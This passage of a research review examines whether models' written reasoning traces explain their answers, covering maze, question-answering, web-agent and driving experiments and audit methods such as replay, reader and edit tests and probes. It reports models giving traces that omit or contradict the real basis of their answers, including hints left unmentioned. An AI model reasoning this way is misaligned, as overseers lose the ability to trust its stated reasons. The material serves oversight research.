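| Cave-like, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

In the third row, answers improve while traces get worse. Multiplying the row's figures gives shares of all the test mazes. Before reinforcement learning, the student produced a correct plan with a valid trace on 45.6% of mazes and a correct plan with an invalid trace on 10.6%. Afterwards, the figures were 38.7% and 50.4%. Halfway through, the share with both a correct plan and a valid trace had risen to 53.8%, so the student's valid reasoning had become more useful at first. In the second half, that share fell by 15 percentage points while plan accuracy rose by another 6.7 points.

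The student trained on Wilson mazes went through the same process, and its traces stayed valid. So an outcome reward can separate the correctness of answers from the validity of traces, but it doesn't always. The shape of the mazes may explain the difference, though the experiments don't test this. A Wilson maze has only one route between any two cells, while a cave-like grid often has several, so a flawed search of the grid can still end in an acceptable path.

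The 81.1% also comes from a single training run. A second run with different starting weights produced 64.9% correct plans, and the paper reports its trace validity as 58.9%. For all five kinds of test maze, the second run's validity figure is just below its plan accuracy, which suggests that it is a share of all mazes instead of a share of correct plans. If so, the figure comparable to 81.1% would be about 91%. Validity therefore differs between the runs by about 22 points if the 58.9% is a share of correct plans, and by about 10 if it is a share of all mazes. The fall from 81.1% to 43.4% is larger than either difference.

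The network doesn't necessarily ignore an invalid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues recorded the first error in each trace, pooling all five kinds of test maze. With reinforcement learning, the cave-trained student's malformed entries fell from 31% of all responses to 22%, while attempts to close a cell that the search had never opened rose from 18% to 40%. A trace that skips an entry in this way could still contain the right path and guide the answer.

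The swapped traces are better evidence for step 3. They contain nothing about the maze being solved, so the students that learned from them must have found their paths from the input. These students did about as well on Wilson mazes as the students that learned from correct traces, and much better on cave-like ones.

The traces still helped. A network trained on Wilson mazes without traces solved 10.0% of them, while one trained with swapped traces solved 83.3%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that traces need to be consistent in form more than correct in meaning. The extra tokens may also give the network more computation before it has to answer, or learning to predict searches may teach it how grids work. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

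Some further runs more closely resemble learning from a flawed teacher. The researchers trained students on 50,000 Wilson mazes with only some of the traces swapped, then rewarded them for correct answers.

| Share of traces swapped | Correct plans, before and after | Valid traces among them, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| One half | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
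| Three quarters | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

The reward made the student's reasoning more valid when most of the traces were sound, and less valid when half or more were wrong. But swapped traces are wrong at random, unlike a rule's errors in a blind spot. The cave-trained student also shows that sound traces alone don't guarantee the better result.

Trace validity also fell on unfamiliar problems. Another student learned from Wilson mazes with A* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct plans had valid traces. On mazes with traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of its correct plans had valid traces. An auditor who checks traces on typical inputs will therefore overestimate how reliable they are on unusual ones, where a rule system's blind spots tend to be.

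Most of the students discussed in earlier sections began as pre-trained models, and the results for such models are different. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the searches written in English. It solved nearly all new Wilson mazes whatever traces it had learned from. On mazes from a different generator, which have long corridors, it solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, and every one of those plans had a valid trace. It solved 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with no traces, so the content of the traces evidently mattered. On one kind of cave-like grid, however, it solved 61.5% after training without traces and 53.4% after training on correct ones. The paper presents these results as broadly consistent with those of the small networks, but they favour correct traces more than that suggests. It reports no reinforcement learning for this model,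 so we don't know whether its traces would have stayed valid under an outcome reward.

### Rules for answering questions

A second group of experiments uses pre-trained models and traces that a program built from a fixed scheme. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) divided questions about a supplied text into two steps, in which the student classifies the question and then picks out the facts that answer it. One question lists a man's jobs with their dates and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. In the correct trace, the relation in time is "during" and the relevant fact is that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, so the answer is the museum.

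Because each step has a known right answer, software can mark the trace and the final answer separately. The researchers trained two small models in three ways: on answers alone, on correct traces followed by correct answers, and on incorrect traces followed by correct answers. An incorrect trace gave the wrong type of question and an irrelevant fact. Bhambri and colleagues report these accuracies for the final answers:

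| Questions | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (events that overlap in time) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| MARCO (questions typed into a search engine) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (simple reasoning puzzles) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
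| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on correct traces gave better accuracy than training on incorrect ones in three of the six comparisons and worse accuracy in the other three. Correct traces beat training on answers alone only on MARCO, and by just 0.3 points for one of the two models. With a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on CoTemp was 82.9% with answers only, 82.0% with correct traces and 79.3% with incorrect ones. So a student can learn to answer well while writing reasons that don't support its answers, although training on incorrect reasons sometimes lowered accuracy.

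The paper's best-known figure, 28%, is easy to misread. According to the abstract, correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28% of test problems, which most naturally means that the trace and the answer were both right on 28% of all problems. According to the project's web page, correct traces led to correct answers "only 28% of the time", which would mean that a right trace was usually followed by a wrong answer. The paper doesn't show the calculation behind the number.

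On the bAbI puzzles, the student answered about 94% correctly, but most of its right answers followed an incorrect trace. Trace and answer were both right on 22.6% of the puzzles, while on 71.5% the answer was right and the trace was wrong. The first figure is low because correct traces were rare. The student picked the right facts on only 24.7% of the puzzles. If a correct trace needs both steps to be right, at most 24.7% of the traces were correct, and at least 91% of those came before a right answer. The student's answers were about as reliable after an incorrect trace as after a correct one.

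Bhambri and colleagues also found no statistically significant relationship between trace correctness and answer correctness. They tested this on the models trained on incorrect traces. Training had taught those models to put right answers after wrong reasons, so we would expect independence. A test on the models trained on correct traces would have been more informative. The scoring of cited facts is also in doubt. On CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B scored 73.6% for citing the right facts after being trained to cite the wrong ones. On MARCO, both small models scored higher on this measure when trained on incorrect traces than on correct ones. Either the measure is lenient or some of the "incorrect" facts were relevant.

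The researchers then asked 100 people, in four groups of 25, to rate traces on a five-point scale. Each group saw five questions with answers and one type of trace. The types were long traces from DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model; summaries of those traces; explanations that a model wrote after the fact; and the short correct traces from the rule-based scheme. Readers gave the rule-based traces an average of 4.86 for helping them understand why the model had reached its conclusion, and the R1 traces 3.31. They rated the mental effort of reading the R1 traces at 4.65, against 2.31 for the rule-based traces. But training on R1 traces produced the most accurate students for every model except Qwen3-8B, and training on the rule-based traces produced the least accurate.

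The readers couldn't tell whether a trace had produced the answer beside it, so their ratings measure how clear an explanation seemed. This matters for anyone auditing a network trained on a rule system, because short traces in a fixed format most convinced people that they understood the model. In the same experiments, models wrote traces in that format before answers that didn't depend on them.

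### A trace can help without giving the whole reason

Other experiments show that the quality of written reasoning affects performance. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained a model with nine billion weights to operate websites by imitating recorded sessions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each recorded step contains Gemini's reasoning followed by an action, such as clicking a button. They varied the reasoning in the training data and tested each resulting model on the same 381 tasks.

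| Reasoning in the training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| Cut off after 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Cut off after 250 characters | 26.8% |
| No training on the sessions | 31.0% |

The student completed about 30 fewer tasks when the reasoning was removed. When the reasoning was cut off at 500 characters, the student completed ten fewer tasks than with no reasoning, which could be chance, but with a cutoff of 250 it completed 26 fewer. Lù and Reddy think the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought, and that this is worse than acting without writing anything.

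This seems to conflict with the mazes, where traces about the wrong problem did little harm. The amount of training may partly explain the difference. The small maze networks had 500,000 examples to learn from that a swapped trace was irrelevant, while the web student had about 16,000. A swapped trace is also complete and always has the same form, while a truncated one stops at an arbitrary point. The web student's teacher was a large language model with varied reasoning, so the result may not apply to the repetitive traces of a rule system.

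Even when reasoning traces clearly improve the student's answers, the improvement doesn't show that the traces give the real reasons for those answers. Removing the traces from the training data tests only whether the student does better with them than without them, not whether they state what its answers depended on.

A student of the small rule could easily write a trace that helps it answer but doesn't explain the answer. Given "No study has found that magnesium causes quadriplegia", it writes out the rule's usual trace. This may help it find the two names and see which is supposed to cause which, so removing the trace might lower its accuracy. But it answers False because of the words "No study has found", which the trace leaves out.

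The example also shows that the network's answers can improve while its stated reasons stay crude even if it uses its trace, as long as it also uses something else. This is a weaker condition than the swapped mazes might suggest.

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) accept that writing text before an answer improves accuracy. But they argue that the text may do this only by changing the probabilities of the words that follow, without leading to the answer by any logic a reader could check. They therefore think people who treat the text as a record of thinking will trust it too much. The maze and question-answering results support the claim that traces needn't explain answers, but they don't show that traces never do. On the long-corridor mazes, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid search before every correct plan and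 did much better than the versions trained on swapped traces or no traces.

### Why a sound teacher can't settle the question

None of these teachers was crude. A* finds a shortest path every time, and Bhambri and colleagues built their correct traces from known answers to each step. Their incorrect traces, like the swapped searches, were deliberately wrong and had no consistent logic of their own. The experiments show that a student's answers and traces can differ in accuracy, but they don't show a student keeping a weak rule's reasons while giving better answers than the rule.

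If a student kept its teacher's reasons and gave better answers, a checker of its maze traces would find a legal search followed by a plan that the search doesn't lead to. Valmeekam and colleagues counted these mismatches. During reinforcement learning, they fell from 6.7% to 3.8% of the cave-trained student's responses, while traces with illegal steps became much more common. (The researchers counted only the first error in each trace, so these figures leave out any mismatch that followed an illegal step.) The student's traces fell below the teacher's level, becoming worse copies of a good procedure.

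A* is a sound teacher. A student that carries it out correctly reaches a right answer, so it gains no reward for departing from the search. With a crude teacher, copying the procedure faithfully leads to the wrong answer throughout the teacher's blind spot, so training on outcomes rewards the student for moving away from that answer. The student could do so by improving the procedure it writes down, or by writing the old procedure and giving a different answer.

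A small change to the maze experiment would test whether answers can improve while the stated reasons stay crude. The teacher could be a rule that always moves to the unvisited neighbouring cell closest to the goal and turns back only at dead ends. On a cave-like grid with several routes, this rule will often choose an unnecessarily long one, and researchers could find every such maze by running A* alongside it. They would train a student on the rule's traces and paths, then reward only the shortest paths. On the mazes where the rule does badly, they would check whether the student's traces still follow it. If they do, but the student's paths are shorter, the stated reasons don't explain the improvement. The reasons would have improved along with the answers if the traces depart from the rule and lead step by step to the shorter path. The student should be a pre-trained model, because Qwen3-8B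 responded to the content of its traces differently from the small networks, and because a student without other knowledge has less to leave out of its reasons.

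## Testing from outputs whether the stated reasons lead to the answer

An auditor can compare a student's stated reasons with its answers without access to the network's weights. In the replay test, the auditor runs the rules on the facts in the trace and compares the result with the student's answer. In the reader test, a second model tries to predict the student's answer from the trace. In the edit test, the auditor changes the trace and checks whether the answer changes with it. The replay and reader tests show whether the stated reasons are enough to reach the answer, and the edit test shows whether the student uses them.

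### Replaying the stated reasons

The replay test needs a working copy of the rule system and a set of gold-labelled cases. It has four steps:

1. Record the student's trace and answer for each case.
2. Extract the facts and steps in the trace, leaving out its conclusion.
3. Run the rules on those facts instead of on the original input.
4. Compare the rules' output with the student's answer.

Suppose a student of CheXpert, the program that labels X-ray reports, is given a report with the misspelling "cariomegaly" and writes in its trace that the report affirms cardiomegaly. CheXpert doesn't detect the misspelled word, but given the facts in the trace it outputs Positive, the same answer as the student, so the trace accounts for the correction. Now suppose a student of the small rule about chemicals and diseases answers False for "No study has found that magnesium causes quadriplegia", and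 its trace contains only the rule's usual facts about word order. Given those facts, the rule outputs True, so the trace doesn't account for the student's answer.

Extraction is easy when traces have a fixed format, as the A* traces in the maze experiments did. A language model usually has to translate free text, and it may tidy up the reasoning. The translation instructions in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) guard against this by requiring the exact variable names already declared and forbidding any added reasoning. *LogicTrack* (2026), which audits reasoning with formal logic solvers, also checks whether an assumption brings in information that the context doesn't support. Its software records a question as unanswered if it can't find an answer in the response. A replay test should likewise have a category for unreadable traces, so that nobody has to guess what they mean.

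Developers can make replay easier by controlling the format. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a model that lists the premises, the inference rule and a single conclusion for each step. The last conclusion has to match one of the possible answers. A program can check this list line by line. But the model reasons freely before it writes the list, so a valid list shows that the answer follows from the premises, not that the model reached it that way.

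The same limit applies to replay in general. Where the rules are right, their usual trace leads to the right answer whether or not the student used it, so the auditor learns very little from a match. Cases where the student and the rules disagree are more informative. In some of these, the student's answer will be worse than its trace. On questions about overlapping events, Bhambri and colleagues found that a small model trained on correct traces and answers wrote a correct trace and then a wrong answer in up to 51.8% of cases.

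### A constructed audit

The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. An auditor has 1,000 gold-labelled cases from a task with two possible answers. The rules get 800 right and the student gets 900 right.

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules right | 780 | 20 |
| Rules wrong | 120 | 80 |

The student has corrected 60% of the rules' errors and broken 2.5% of their right answers. The auditor replays the traces for the 120 corrected cases. In 20 of them the stated facts lead to the student's answer, and in the other 100 they lead to the rules' wrong answer. The unexplained share of the gains is

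$$\hat p=\frac{100}{120}\approx 0.83,\qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{120}}\approx 0.07$$

so the trace fails to explain 83% of the gains, within about 7 percentage points. The margin covers only the luck of which cases entered the sample. It doesn't cover mistakes in the replay itself, and three kinds of mistake or misunderstanding could produce the same result innocently.

The first check is for parsing errors, because the extraction software may have dropped a sentence that contained the real reason. The auditor can measure how often this happens by running the software on the rules' own traces, whose facts are known, and by reading a sample of the student's traces.

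The student may also have misstated a fact. If a driving student gives a gap as 12.8 m when it is really 13.1 m, and the rule's threshold is 12.9 m, the replay can reach a different answer even though the student had no hidden reason for its decision. Comparing the stated facts with the input will catch this, and so will repeating the replay with slightly different numbers.

The test is most misleading when a trace names a factor the rules lack. Suppose the student writes, "The sentence reports that no study found a link, so the answer is False." The rules have no variable for negation, so the extraction software discards that remark and the replay outputs True. The test then counts the reason as unstated, even though the trace stated it clearly. To avoid this, the software should save anything that doesn't fit the rules' variables, and a person who hasn't seen the input should judge whether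 the saved remarks lead to the answer.

If a closer reading of the 100 traces found 10 with parsing errors or misread facts and 15 that named negation, and all 25 supported the student's answers, 75 gains would remain unexplained, or about 63% of the 120, plus or minus 9 percentage points. The 20 traces that passed also need checking, because a student could write that the disease comes first in the negated sentence, which is false but makes the rule output False. The replay would then match the student's answer even though the stated reason was wrong.

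A single agreement figure for the whole test set would hide the problem. If every trace outside the corrected cases replays to the rules' own answer, the replay matches the student on 780 + 80 + 20 = 880 cases, or 88%. An auditor who reported only that figure would imply that the traces usually explain the answers, which is true only because the rules are usually right.

The 83% describes the corrected cases and shouldn't stand for all the student's traces. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how much a result can change when evaluators keep only right answers. They gave models arithmetic problems made of linked operations, then changed one intermediate value and had a program compute the new answer. GLM-5.3 gave the right new answer to 50.7% of 1,000 changed problems, but to 58.1% of those whose original version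 it had solved. In general the difference is

$$\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}$$

where C is 1 if the model solved the original problem and A is 1 if it solved the changed one. Problems with fewer operations were easier in both versions, which accounts for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's difference. The other three models that made mistakes also did better on the selected problems, though only one of those differences was statistically significant. Each changed problem was a new task, so the experiment tested whether models recalculate when a value changes. It didn't test whether they use the trace they have written.

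### Asking a second model to predict the answer

A reader test doesn't need the rule system, so it also works on traces that no program can replay. The auditor first deletes the student's final answer from the trace, along with any sentence that restates it. A second model, the reader, then predicts the student's answer from the trace alone, from the input alone, and from both together.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give a formal basis for comparing these conditions. In the notation used here, a trace r is sufficient for an answer a if the remaining uncertainty H(a | r) is low. It is complete if the input x adds almost nothing once the trace is known:

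$$I(x;a\mid r)\approx 0$$

If the reader predicts the answer much better from the input and the trace together than from the trace alone, the trace leaves out something relevant in the input. Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency with a separate model because a trace might be informative to the model that wrote it in ways that no outside reader could use.

In the constructed audit, suppose that the reader predicts the student's answer in 25 of the 120 corrected cases from the trace alone, in 108 from the input alone, and in 110 from both. The improvement from 25 to 110 is not strong evidence that the trace leaves out reasons, since the reader may be solving the problem itself and agreeing with the student because both models are good at the task. The low score from the trace alone still shows that the written reasons usually lead to a different answer.

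The opposite mistake is to credit a trace for giving the answer away. To avoid this, *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) separates explanations that let a reader predict the answer without the input from those that don't. It calculates how much the explanations in each group improve predictions over the input alone, then averages the two groups equally. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) points out that this correction becomes fragile when nearly every explanation gives the answer away. If 95 out of 100 do, the other five determine half the score. Rule traces are likely to have this problem, because a complete set of rule facts determines the rule's output even with the last line deleted.

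In a harder version of the test, the reader predicts the model's answer to a changed question. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) give the reader the original question with the model's trace and answer, and compare its predictions with those of a reader that sees the original answer but not the trace. For the more varied of their changed questions, they keep only those on which the reader's own answer differs from the model's, so the reader can't succeed just by solving the problem.

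This version suits the small rule. The auditor replaces "No study has found that magnesium causes quadriplegia" with "A new study has found that magnesium causes quadriplegia". If the student's trace mentions only the position and order of the words, the reader has no reason to expect a different answer. The student answers False to one and True to the other, which shows that it depends on the opening words. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a complementary test, in which the auditor changes the factors that the trace called decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

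Even a perfect score on a reader test doesn't show that the student used its stated reasons. The student could choose an answer first and then write a convincing argument for it, and the reader would still predict the answer easily.

### Editing the trace

To find out whether the student uses its trace, the auditor has to interfere with it:

1. Keep the input fixed and choose a fact in the student's trace.
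2. Change that fact so that the rules would give an answer different from the student's original one.
3. Correct every later line that depends on it, or delete those lines and let the student continue.
4. Record whether the student gives the answer that the edited trace supports.
5. Repeat with rewordings that leave the meaning unchanged, which should leave the answer unchanged too.

Step 2 is easier here than for most reasoning models because running the rules gives the exact expected answer. The condition in that step matters most in a blind spot. If the student already answers False for the negated sentence, reversing the word order in its trace makes the rules output False too. The student would then seem to follow the edit, even though the edit had no effect on its answer.

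In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed several tests of this kind on a model with 175 billion weights. In one test, a second model put a mistake into the reasoning and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The correct reasoning multiplies the two percentages to get 7.2%. When the second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6% and, because that wasn't among the options, chose 4.67%.

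The model didn't always depend on its reasoning so heavily. The written reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. How much the model depended on its reasoning didn't reliably show whether the reasoning helped. On a set of logic questions, accuracy was 42% without reasoning and 43% with it, yet the model depended on its reasoning more there than in any other task except algebra.

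Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy, so extra tokens alone didn't explain the benefit. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which is evidence against a hidden code in its wording. Larger models often produced less faithful reasoning than smaller ones. That result comes from 2023 models with no special training in reasoning.

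An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. *Project Ariadne* (2026) treats an edit as a formal intervention on one step and regenerates everything after it, so the new trace may diverge from the old one. The student might correct the mistake or recover the original fact from another line. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), changing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, which the paper attributes to redundancy in long reasoning.

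A step's influence on the answer also depends on its position. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which steps stopped influencing the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning. For these reasons, if an auditor changes a fact in one late line of a planner log and the answer stays the same, that is weak evidence that the student ignores the log. The auditor should change the fact everywhere it appears.

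Asking the student what influenced its answer is no substitute for testing its outputs. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a hint at the start of a model's reasoning, kept the question the same, and then asked the model why its answer had changed. As the title indicates, the hint affected the answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention it.

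### A driving model that ignored a contradictory decision

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) applies edits and ablations to models that write their reasoning before planning a car's next three seconds. The ablations remove something, usually from both training and testing. The dataset, DriveMind, has about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a collection of recorded human driving. The student receives camera images and a text description of the car's current position and velocity, last three seconds of movement, and route.

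The reasoning came from GPT-4.1, not from a rule system. GPT-4.1 saw an accurate description of the scene and the path the human driver later took, and had to explain the path as if the driver had not yet taken it. These traces are therefore after-the-fact explanations, and the experiment can't show how a student would treat a log of a planner's real calculations.

The table gives scores out of 100 over three seconds. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's, and the closed-loop score rates the driving in simulation for safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules.

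| Student | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Same student, contradictory decision inserted into its trace | 92.39 | 92.17 |
| Same student, images from a contradictory scene | 92.36 | 92.27 |
| Trained without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Trained without reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Trained with reasoning, but without vehicle state, history and route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

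A student that was never given images drove as well as one that was, so a model can evidently score well on the benchmark by continuing the car's recent movement. This was also true on hard scenes, where the closed-loop score was 88.84 for the student without images and 88.56 for the full student.

The student trained without reasoning is a separate network, so its score doesn't show that the first student ignored its own trace. Song and colleagues tested this more directly. They replaced the first student's decision with one from a different driving scene and let the student continue to its plan, and the scores barely changed.

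That result has two weaknesses. First, the edit left the rest of the reasoning in place, including the description of the scene, so the student may have relied on those parts. Second, over three seconds, the open-loop measure counts a plan as a miss only if some point is more than six metres from the human driver's path, so the inserted decision could have moved the plan by several metres without lowering the score. Measuring the distance between the plans before and after the edit would show whether it did.

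Song and colleagues did measure such distances when they changed the text input. Their perturbation probe adds a small sideways component, a fraction δ of the car's speed, to the velocity given in the text, while the images stay the same. If p is the original end point of the plan and p̃ the new one, the probe reports the average distance between them and a relative version:

$$\text{MFD}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert p_i-\tilde p_i\rVert,\qquad \text{RID}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert p_i-\tilde p_i\rVert}{\delta\, v_i\, T}$$

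Here v is the car's speed and T is the length of the plan. The denominator is how far the car would drift if the planner carried the added velocity forward. At 9 m/s, with δ at 0.1, that is 2.7 m over three seconds. With δ at 0.1, the plans of a student also trained with reinforcement learning moved by 5.89 m on average, and the relative figure was 2.17. With δ at 0.02, the figures were 0.55 m and 1.00. For GPT-4o, tested without any driving training, they were 2.55 m and 1.35 with δ at 0.1.

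A relative figure of 1 isn't necessarily a fault, because a planner has good reason to rely on its speed sensor. A figure above 2 means the student amplified a small change that the images contradicted. The probe therefore measures dependence on the text input, and shows that the student ignored the trace only if the trace stayed the same while the plan changed. This happened in the paper's examples, including one at a red light with pedestrians nearby, where the student's reasoning was still that the car should remain stopped but its plan swerved sideways.

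The mirrored-history test provides stronger evidence. Song and colleagues left the car's current state alone but reversed the sideways part of its past movement, so that a history of drifting left became one of drifting right. The student's planned manoeuvre reversed direction. In every sample they tested, the student gave correct reasons for turning one way, then planned a turn the other way. Neither the benchmark's leniency nor a missing detail in the trace can explain these contradictions. But the inputs were artificial, so the 100% rate isn't an estimate of how often such contradictions arise in normal driving.

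Improving the traces didn't fix the plans. In another version, the researchers rewarded the student for mentioning the relevant traffic lights, signs and road users. It learned to mention more than 70% of them on average, but the same sideways velocity still moved its plans by 5.77 m.

The paper also reports attention, the weights a network uses when it combines information from earlier tokens. In the final layer, while writing the plan, the student gave 27.0% of its attention to the text about the car's state, history and route, 19.4% to its own reasoning and 1.8% to the images. Song and colleagues take this as support for their view that the plan depends on the text input. But in the middle layer, the reasoning received more attention than that text (21.1% against 17.9%). Attention shares also don't prove cause, because a token can receive a large share without affecting the output, or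 a small share and still determine it.

### A driving model that followed its trace

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found almost the opposite for another kind of decision. Their model also writes its reasoning first, then either picks a direction or plans a path to a target. In one test, they replaced its reasoning with a fixed trace that didn't fit the scene. In another, they kept its reasoning but inverted the direction words.

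| Reasoning | F1 for directions | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.14% | 1.83 m |
| Fixed and mismatched | 11.84% | 2.00 m |
| Its own, with directions inverted | 16.80% | 1.88 m |

The choice of direction depended heavily on the trace, but the path hardly did. The path result agrees with DriveMind. Direction and path probably differ because the trace contains a word such as "left", which the model can copy into its answer, but not the positions that make up a path.

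Lin and colleagues interpret the second edit as evidence that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning and doesn't just match words. The edit doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the words they inverted are the ones a copying model would copy. To test the reasoning itself, they would have to change a fact about the scene, remove the stated direction and see which direction the model chose. A model that picked a direction from the images, wrote reasons to match and copied the direction at the end could produce the same result in the current test.

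The edit test also differs from an ablation, because a student can depend on its reasoning even if it would have done better trained without it. A version of the model trained without reasoning scored 73.49%, slightly better than the version whose accuracy collapsed when its reasoning was wrong.

### Hints, and traces that leave something out

Much of the research on faithful reasoning uses hints instead of editing the trace. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem by showing, as Hase and Potts recount, that models interpret the evidence in a prompt selectively to reach conclusions that seem predetermined. Researchers usually add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

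Models trained to reason at length do better on such tests, though not consistently. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three of these models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but the comparison used only one type of hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases in a 2025 experiment, and that faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models in a 2026 evaluation. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

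Jia and colleagues examined science questions on which a hint had changed the answer. Four large language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave its answers with and without its reasoning. Removing the reasoning made less difference to Qwen3-8B, so this measure ranked the two models in the opposite order. An auditor who tests students only by deleting their reasoning could therefore trust the wrong one.

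The scoring method can also change the result. Pan and Pan cite an experiment in which two ways of classifying the same responses gave 74.4% and 69.7%, and the choice of method could reverse the ranking of models. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared scores from removing reasoning steps with human judgements, and reports in its title that detecting unfaithfulness this way fails where models are wrong. Those cases include every error a network inherits from the rule system it learned from.

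*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. In its experiments, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. But for some models, more than half of those traces passed other tests of faithfulness, because removing a step from the model's memory or replacing the trace with dots changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through the trace without appearing in it, for example by changing which facts the model discusses.

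Zaman and Srivastava then sampled many traces for each question. One small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata. They conclude that not mentioning a hint doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. This is a fair correction to the strongest claims, but it does little to help an overseer, who normally reads only one trace.

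The distinction matters because a student of a rule system can use its trace and still leave out the deciding reason, as with the negated sentence about magnesium. Such a student might pass the edit test on ordinary sentences. Replaying its trace for the negated one would show that something was missing, but not what. The auditor could then find the negation quickly by changing one part of the input at a time, because the negation is in the sentence. If the student had instead learned to respond to the style of a particular hospital's notes, the auditor would have to think of that possibility before testing it.

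## Looking inside the network for knowledge the stated reasons omit

A student may correctly answer False for "No study has found that magnesium causes quadriplegia" while its trace mentions only word order. An auditor with the network's weights can then look inside it for the missing reason. The auditor has to show both that the student represents the negation and that its answer depends on that representation.

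### From a suspected variable to an intervention

A network's activations are the numbers that each layer computes for each token. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from those numbers, while the network itself stays fixed. A linear probe uses a weighted sum:

$$P(z=1\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and token, and z is the property, which equals 1 if the sentence denies the causal claim. Training sets w and b, and σ converts the sum to a probability. The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations, which the auditor needs for the last of these steps:

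1. Examine the cases the student corrected and find something they share that the rules can't represent, such as negation.
2. Label new sentences for that property, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest.
3. Repeat with an untrained copy of the network, and again with shuffled labels.
4. Alter the student's activations along w and record what happens to its answer and its trace.

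In step 2, the test set needs sentences such as "Magnesium causes quadriplegia, for which there is no cure", which contains "no" but affirms the claim. Otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting a single word. Comparison with an untrained network guards against the same mistake, because even a network with random weights preserves a good deal of information about which words it received. Only the trained network's advantage over the untrained one counts as evidence of learning.

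Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how much it can learn by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced this kind of control and defined a probe's selectivity as its score on the real labels minus its score on random ones. The shuffling should preserve anything else that might predict the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state will let a model solve a task. States from early in the model's reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still scored higher, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the chance that a probe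 ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

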